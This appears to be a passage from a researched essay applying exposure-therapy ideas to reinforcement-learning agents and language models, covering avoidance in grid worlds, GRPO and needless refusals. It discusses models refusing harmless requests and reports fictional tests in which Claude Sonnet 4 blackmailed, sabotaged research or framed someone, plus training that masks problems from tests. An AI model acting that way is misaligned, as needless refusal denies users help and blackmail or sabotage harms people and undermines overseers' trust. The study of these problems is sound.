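The policy-gradient agent that skipped the correction needed only 23 forced trials. The drawback is that this kind of learning is close to imitation. An imitation learner raises the probability of whatever action a teacher demonstrates. The uncorrected method does the same with the forced action, but scales the change by how good the result was.

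Whether forcing an action backfires depends on how the agent evaluates the reward. Suppose avoiding earns a reward of 2 and the forced action earns 1. An agent that compares the forced action's reward with its own average reward will learn to take that action less. But an agent that treats any positive reward as a success will learn to take it more, and can end up preferring the worse action because its designers kept forcing it. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes a safer method, related to imitation, that moves the policy towards the action the agent currently estimates to be best and does not get stuck when that action has a low probability. The method depends on that estimate being right, so exposure would have to correct the estimate first.

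Cao and colleagues show that training can also work without importance weights if it penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy and compares each result with a suitable average. But the outcome depends on the reference policy and on the strength of the penalty, *β*. At the optimum, an action's odds are its odds under the reference policy multiplied by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the action's advantage over the alternative. If the reference is the avoidant agent's own policy, which takes the action with a probability of 0.001, and *d* is 1, then a *β* of 0.1 raises the probability to 96%, but a *β* of 0.2 raises it only to 13%. With this reference, a strong penalty therefore preserves much of the avoidance, however many forced trials the agent goes through.

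### A temporary cost in a grid world

Prasad (2026) tested exposure directly in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and moved around a small grid with two equally distant goals. The better goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, which killed any agent that stepped into it. The other goal was in the open but worth only 15% as much.

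To induce avoidance, Prasad penalized the agents at every step in proportion to the share of the hazards they could see, so even walking safely down the corridor incurred a penalty. Agents chose the better goal 43% of the time at the lowest of four penalty levels and never at the highest, where they still reached the other goal. In a second task, agents received a shock on the short route to a goal and learned to take a long detour.

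Prasad then continued training the most avoidant agents. Some kept the penalty, some had it removed, and others had exposure training, which added a cost for using the safe route. The cost started with a coefficient of 0.5 and declined to zero. Prasad tested the exposed agents in the original environment, without the cost. The table shows how often agents took the feared route, with the number of training runs in brackets.

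| Further training | Lava corridor | Shock route |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty kept | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| Penalty removed | 20% (5) | 20% (5) |
| Temporary cost on the safe route | 93% (15) | 90% (10) |

Removing the penalty was not enough to end avoidance in most agents. Prasad's explanation is that the safe route kept working, so they never returned to the penalized one. Results from other agents in the same experiments support this. Prasad had rewarded some for returning repeatedly to a checkpoint or staying on a particular tile, and they stopped once the reward ended. Their trained behavior kept taking them to the place where the reward had been, so they encountered its absence. Denrell and March's hot stove effect has the same asymmetry between avoided and repeated actions.

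The treatment that Prasad calls response prevention penalized agents for taking the safe route but never blocked it. It was more like the payments that Pittig and Wong offered their volunteers for not avoiding.

Prasad also tried rewarding agents for reaching the feared route, but this failed because they never went there. In theory, rewarding the feared route should be equivalent to penalizing the safe one, because the average policy-gradient update depends only on the difference between the two routes, and a bonus of 0.5 on one changes that difference as much as a penalty of 0.5 on the other. But an agent learns from the episodes it actually goes through. If it takes the feared route once in 100,000 episodes, it may never receive the bonus, whereas it receives the penalty almost every time. The unexpected loss probably makes it less likely to take the safe route, so it tries other actions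 and eventually finds the feared route.

### Recovery or a new habit

Prasad ran only five agents without the penalty. The reported averages and confidence intervals are what one would expect if one of the five recovered completely and the other four not at all, compared with 14 of 15 after exposure in the lava corridor and 9 of 10 on the shock route. If so, chance alone would produce differences this large only about once in 200 experiments for the lava corridor and once in 60 for the shock route. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Prasad also chose the size of the penalty after trying several, so the same penalty might work less well in a new task.

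It is harder to say whether the agents recovered. Treated agents took the lava corridor 93% of the time, compared with 73% for standard PPO agents that had never received the penalty and 53% for untreated agents of the same design as the treated ones. The higher rate may reflect better performance, since the goal behind the lava was worth far more and the treated agents had extra training. But the treatment could also have given them a new habit of avoiding the safe route, because an agent driven off that route stops learning about it, just as it had earlier stopped learning about the corridor. To tell the difference, researchers could make the corridor dangerous again after treatment and see how quickly the agents went back to avoiding it.

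It is also unclear whether an ordinary exploration bonus would have worked as well. Prasad gave one group of agents a bonus for unfamiliar observations, and they chose the better goal every time. But these agents had never learned to avoid that goal, so the result is little evidence of whether the bonus works as a treatment. In a different environment with lava, agents with the same bonus reached the goal only 6% of the time because they kept entering the lava while exploring.

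The treatment has not been shown to work outside small grids. Prasad tried to induce the same avoidance in a three-dimensional environment, but the agents already took the safe route every time without any penalty, so there was no penalty-induced avoidance to treat.

Other recent simulations produced persistent avoidance but did not treat it. In *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025), a simulated robot looking for food remembered where it had eaten something poisonous. It could see the whole map, but in one case it took a 12-move route to avoid cells it remembered as bad when 10 moves would have been enough. Howard writes that such agents need deliberate "therapeutic" interventions to re-test what they have learned to avoid, but did not try one. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), agents that became afraid too easily never approached the states they feared. They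 survived longer but found the goal less often.

### When the action may still be dangerous

Forced exposure is appropriate only if the penalty is outdated. If it isn't, the training makes the agent do what the penalty was meant to prevent. Even in Prasad's experiment, the lava could still kill an agent that no longer avoided the corridor.

An agent also usually stops avoiding an action long before anyone could be confident that the action is safe. The value-based agent in the earlier example stopped avoiding it after about 10 forced trials, but an action that causes harm a quarter of the time would still produce 10 harmless trials in a row about once in 18 attempts. Ruling out a risk of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 harmless trials. Designers should therefore use separate evidence to decide whether an action is safe, rather than assume it is safe because the agent takes it.

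In a simulator, harm during training matters little, and the agent can go through as many trials as it needs. But the simulator contains only the dangers its designers put there. Training there can correct an agent's mistakes about things the designers already know, such as a penalty they removed themselves, but it can't establish whether a real-world hazard has gone. The agent may also learn that the action is safe only in the simulator, as some rats apparently learned that the tone was safe only when the barrier was in sight.

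When an agent must train in the real world, designers can restrict it to actions they have verified as safe. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, unprotected agents violated the safety limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off, while protected agents never did. This protection requires a model that covers everything relevant to safety. The check never accepts an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one. A strict check can therefore keep an outdated avoidance going, now because of the safety system rather than the agent's own learning.

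Krasowski and colleagues describe other methods that start with a cautious set of safe states and extend it as the agent gains experience. This resembles graded exposure, in which each step depends on the result of the last. Such methods can occasionally allow an unsafe action, so they suit cases where a single failure is tolerable. Designers can limit the damage further by reducing the speed or force of the action, capping the number of trials and stopping at the first sign of harm.

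The choice between blocking avoidance and temporarily penalizing it also affects safety. An agent whose avoidance is masked must take the action however bad it expects the result to be. An agent that faces a penalty of 5 for avoiding can still avoid an action that it expects to bring a penalty of 10. This protects the agent if the danger is real, but if the danger has gone, the agent may keep avoiding the action and not learn that the danger has gone. The agent can't tell whether its estimate is outdated, so designers who raise the penalty until it takes the action are relying entirely on their own judgement that the action is now safe.

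## Forcing penalized responses in language-model training

When developers penalize language models for harmful answers, the models often learn to refuse harmless questions too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Suppose a faulty grader penalized a model for answering such questions. The developers have since fixed the grader, so a good answer now earns 1 and a refusal earns 0, but the model still refuses 999 times out of 1,000.

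### Batches without a single answer

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model makes several attempts at each question. The method then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

(The original version also divides by the standard deviation.) Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts is an answer and the rest are refusals, the answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each refusal has −0.125. If all eight are refusals, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the model.

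*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G* as the chance that all attempts in a group get the same reward, where *p* is the chance of success and *G* is the number of attempts. For the refusing model this chance is 99.2%, so only about one group in 125 contains an answer.

Other parts of the training can also help the refusals persist. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined math problems that a model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. Because the rewards did not differ, the updates came mainly from the penalty for departing from a reference model. If the reference is the refusing model itself, this penalty preserves the refusals. Some developers also discard groups of responses with identical rewards, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, which would remove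 nearly all the refused questions from the training.

Encouraging the model to explore may not help much. In *POPE* (2026), a model trained the ordinary way on hard math problems eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Encouraging more varied word choices barely changed the share of problems it failed in all eight attempts. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several more elaborate methods on a graph-search task that their model never solved. None worked, but adding easier examples did. For the refusing model, the easier examples could be similar questions that it sometimes answers, such as how to stop a process. The training would then resemble graded exposure.

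Developers can also penalize the refusals. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes treating a group without any correct answer as if its average reward were 0.1, so that every failure has a negative advantage. This is similar to Prasad's temporary penalty for taking the safe route. But standard policy-gradient updates shrink as an action becomes nearly certain. In a policy with only two options, a penalty of 0.1 on a refusal that is 99.9% likely lowers its logit by only 0.0001 times the learning rate. A real model also has many ways to refuse, and discouraging one may mostly make the others more likely.

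The models could rarely solve the math problems, whereas the refusing model presumably knows how to stop a program. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when models refuse harmless questions, their candidates for the next word still include words that would not begin a refusal. The model may therefore need only the first few words of an answer, which developers can supply during training.

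### Supplying the opening of an answer

The closest equivalent to a barrier in front of the platform is for developers to write the start of an answer and have the model finish it. The reward then depends on how the whole answer turns out. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method for hard math problems, training the model only to continue from the supplied opening, not to reproduce it.

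The model therefore gets direct practice at continuing answers but none at beginning them. Suppose it begins an answer to one question in 500 and finishes half of them, for the original rate of one in 1,000. If training makes it finish every answer but doesn't change how often it begins one, the rate only doubles, to one in 500. Page's rats may have been slow to walk back into the feared compartment for the same reason.

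Training a neural network to continue supplied openings can affect how it begins without one. In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained a model only on problems with supplied openings. The model first improved with openings about as long as those in training, then with shorter ones, and eventually with none. When all the training openings were very long, this took more training, but the model had still measurably improved after 800 steps. A policy that stores a separate score for every situation could not improve in this way, because training on one situation would leave the others unchanged.

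The main experiment used 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, had failed in all 512 attempts. Each problem appeared once without help and three times with 40% to 80% of a correct solution supplied. The model's final solve rate on the original problems was 45 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, fine-tuning on correct solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. For another model, the gain was 30 points.

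It is unclear whether this would work as well for refusals. The middle and the beginning of a math solution depend on much the same ideas, and Setlur and colleagues found that the benefit spread only between closely related problems. A refusing model could learn to finish any answer that someone has started while still declining to start one. The supplied opening would then signal that answering is acceptable, as the barrier apparently came to signal safety for the rats with 20 days of training. Developers can reduce this risk by including questions without an opening and shortening the openings during training. But even a one-word opening would make the choice for the model if its first word determines whether it refuses.

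### Training on answers from elsewhere

Developers can also train the model on complete answers that it did not write. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that groups one answer from a stronger model with seven of the model's own attempts. If the model refuses all seven times, the outside answer has an advantage of 0.875. If *k* of its own attempts succeed, the advantage falls to (7 − *k*)/8. The outside answer therefore has less influence as the model improves, and none once all seven attempts succeed.

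Training covers the whole outside answer, so the model can learn to begin one. But when Yan and colleagues simply mixed in outside answers, the model learned mostly from words to which it already assigned high probability and learned little from unlikely ones. For the refusing model, those unlikely words would include the first word of the answer. This happens because of the same kind of weighting that cancelled the benefit of forcing for simpler agents.

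LUFFY's remedy is to give more weight to unlikely words. Plain mixing raises the logit of a word with probability π in proportion to π(1 − π), and LUFFY multiplies this by 0.1/(π + 0.1)². Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the answer regardless of reward, raises the logit in proportion to 1 − π. The table compares the three updates, leaving out the learning rate and the advantage.

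| Training method | Push on a word with probability 0.001 | Push on a word with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| LUFFY | 0.010 | 0.069 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.999 | 0.5 |

Plain mixing pushes the likely word 250 times as hard as the unlikely one, and LUFFY about 7 times as hard. Fine-tuning pushes hardest on the word the model is least likely to choose, so it should be the fastest way to teach the model to begin an answer.

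In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six math benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for a model that learned only from its own attempts. Without the extra weight on unlikely words, outside answers helped only at first. The result most relevant to refusals is that a weaker model's rewards on hard problems fell to zero when it learned only from its own attempts, but rose steadily with LUFFY.

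Fine-tuning seemed to produce narrower learning. The fine-tuned model scored 44.1 on the math benchmarks, not far behind LUFFY, but 47.5 on three tests outside mathematics, compared with 57.8 for LUFFY. Also, if developers mistakenly train on an answer that still deserves a penalty, a fine-tuned model will imitate it, whereas the reward in the other two methods can count against it.

LUFFY includes an outside answer in every group, although the model needs one only when it has failed on its own. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* describes a more selective version that replaces one failed attempt with a verified success only when every attempt in the group has failed.

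### Refusals that ordinary training can reach

Many refusals are less firm than the one in the example. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a safety-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused 45.3% of the questions in OR-Bench, a test of harmless questions that sound risky. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding only responses that were neither unsafe nor needless refusals. Refusals fell to 11.9% without any supplied openings or outside answers, and unsafe responses to a set of adversarial requests fell from 39.0% to 13.2%. Adding a second model that commented on the first one's drafts reduced refusals to 9.9% and unsafe responses to 4.6%.

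This makes sense if the model sometimes answered the questions it tended to refuse. At a refusal rate of 45%, about 99% of groups of eight would contain both answers and refusals. But 45% is an average, and the model may have refused some questions every time. Those questions may make up much of the remaining 11.9%, and forced exposure would be most useful for them.

Training for an unrelated purpose can also remove refusals. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), fine-tuning one model to sound warmer cut its refusals on a set of medical questions from 633 to 50, though another model refused more often after similar training. This is a reason to doubt that the effects of penalties persist in language models as they do in animals, since a rat with a firm habit of stepping onto its platform does not lose it when an experimenter teaches it something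 else.

### What the penalty leaves behind

Forced trials correct a value-based agent's stored estimate of an action's value, but a language model trained with GRPO has no separate store of such estimates. The old penalties changed its weights so that refusals became more likely.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022. *Shard Theory*, an overview, describes it as a research program on how an agent's history of reinforcement shapes its values. The theory holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The pleasure strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to tell a joke, and over time this creates an influence on the person's decisions in similar situations. Turner and Pope call such influences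 shards. In this view, a trained agent need not be trying to obtain reward, because its behaviour comes from the computations that past rewards have strengthened.

If this is right, forced exposure would change the refusing model only if training strengthened the computations that produce answers until they outweighed those that produce refusals in the same situations. Calling this "correcting an estimate" is misleading. The model's refusals do not depend on an expected penalty, so evidence that the penalty is gone would not by itself change them.

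The way GRPO works supports part of this conclusion even if shard theory is wrong. If the developers had removed the penalty without adding a reward, answers and refusals would both have earned 0, and every advantage would have been zero however many answers the developers forced. A rat on the grid can learn from a tone without a shock because it expected the shock. GRPO compares the rewards of the model's attempts with each other rather than with an expectation, so the absence of a penalty has no effect unless answering earns more than refusing.

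In actor-critic terms, the refusing model is an actor without a critic, so it has no overestimate of danger that more blocking could correct. Some training methods use a critic, but it is normally a separate part that developers leave out of the finished model.

Still, a language model may contain something like an expectation in its weights. It may have learned from documents that assistants are supposed to decline certain questions, and new documents might change that expectation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they should behave, then gave them all the same fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents were used. In this respect, language models resemble the people in Lovibond's theory, who can learn that a danger has passed by being told. Shard theory is also hard to test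 against this alternative, because its original version did not define a shard mathematically or give a way to find one in a network.

### When harmful requests get answers too

Training that changes shared computations will probably also affect how the model answers questions outside the training set. If the refusing model learns to answer questions about killing computer processes, it may also become more willing to answer questions about killing people.

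Unnecessary refusals arise because harmless and harmful requests often have a lot in common. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that a request for help with a fraudulent video also contains harmless parts, such as asking for help and creating a video. A model that learns to refuse the whole request may associate refusal with those parts. The researchers removed the harmful content from requests used in safety training and gave a model what was left. The model refused 4% of these harmless versions before safety training and 71% afterwards. The rate fell to 45% as the researchers reworded the versions to be less like the original requests.

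Xue and colleagues then tried two sets of harmless questions with answers, mixing them into the safety training of a model that had rarely refused anything. One was a general collection of about 22,000. The other had only 248, which they made by rewriting the harmful training requests to be harmless.

| Test | Fine-tuning, general → matched examples | Reinforcement learning, general → matched examples |
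|---|---|---|
| School math problems refused | 96% → 1% | 0% → 0% |
| Everyday requests refused | 57% → 21% | 7% → 4% |
| Harmless but risky-sounding requests refused | 99.9% → 59% | 98% → 57% |
| Harmful requests answered | 1% → 8% | 8% → 25% |

The 248 matched examples reduced refusals far more than the general collection did, but the models also answered more harmful requests. With reinforcement learning, the rate of answering harmful requests tripled but stayed well below the 86% before any safety training. When the researchers made the harmless examples less similar to the harmful ones, the fine-tuned model answered fewer harmful requests but refused more everyday ones. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, so the rates are approximate.

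This trade-off may be milder if the model learns why some requests are harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on several versions of 256 safety examples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless questions in one test when the training responses opened with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, 71% when they gave only the reason, and 80% when the reason referred to the particular request. Answers to harmful requests increased much less, from 2% to between 2% and 6%, depending on the test and version. Because a stock refusal is the same for every request, a model can learn to produce it whenever it meets a word like "kill", whereas a reason that mentions people getting hurt doesn't fit a question about killing a software process.

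Both experiments were designed to keep a model from learning needless refusals during safety training, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to remove refusals that a model had already learned. Removing them could have different side effects, so developers would have to keep measuring both kinds of error, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does in its audit of language models.

### Passing one test and failing others

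A correction can also generalize too little. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B's rate of useful responses rose from 57% to 99% on the researchers' own test, but only from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench, whose questions other researchers had written. The model had therefore probably learned, in part, to recognize the style of its training questions.

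The safety scores did not fall, and they rose sharply for models that reason at length. But the scoring was lenient toward cautious responses. A partial answer that avoided anything harmful counted as useful if the question was harmless and as safe if the question was harmful. A model that answered everything this way would get full marks on both tests, and the models were trained on answers in a similar style, which combined helpful information with warnings about unsafe uses.

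Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a clearer case of narrow learning. They were trying to remove a bad behaviour rather than restore a good one, but the problem is the same. In fictional tests where Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, it did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

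The training worked much better when the example responses also discussed ethics and values, which reduced the rate to about 3%. But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can be worse than it looks, because it makes a test less able to detect a remaining problem. The same could happen if developers trained the refusing model on questions about Python processes and then tested it on more such questions.

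In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant itself never faces the kind of situation used in the test. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on the advice also did better in an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

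This success weakens the case for forced exposure, because the model improved without practising the right action in the situation where it had gone wrong, which is the one thing response prevention always provides. The equivalent for the refusing model would be to train it to explain what makes a request harmful, perhaps by having it advise someone who moderates a website. That might reduce refusals across many topics, including some the developers had not thought to test. It is unknown whether this would work on a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000.

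The training setting also matters. Most of Claude's earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this largely explains why the model misbehaved when it could use software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chats substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools were no use for the requests. Extinguished fear can return in a new place, and a model that has learned to answer in a chat may likewise keep refusing elsewhere. So the developers should also test the refusing model as a programming agent, where it may need to kill a process itself.
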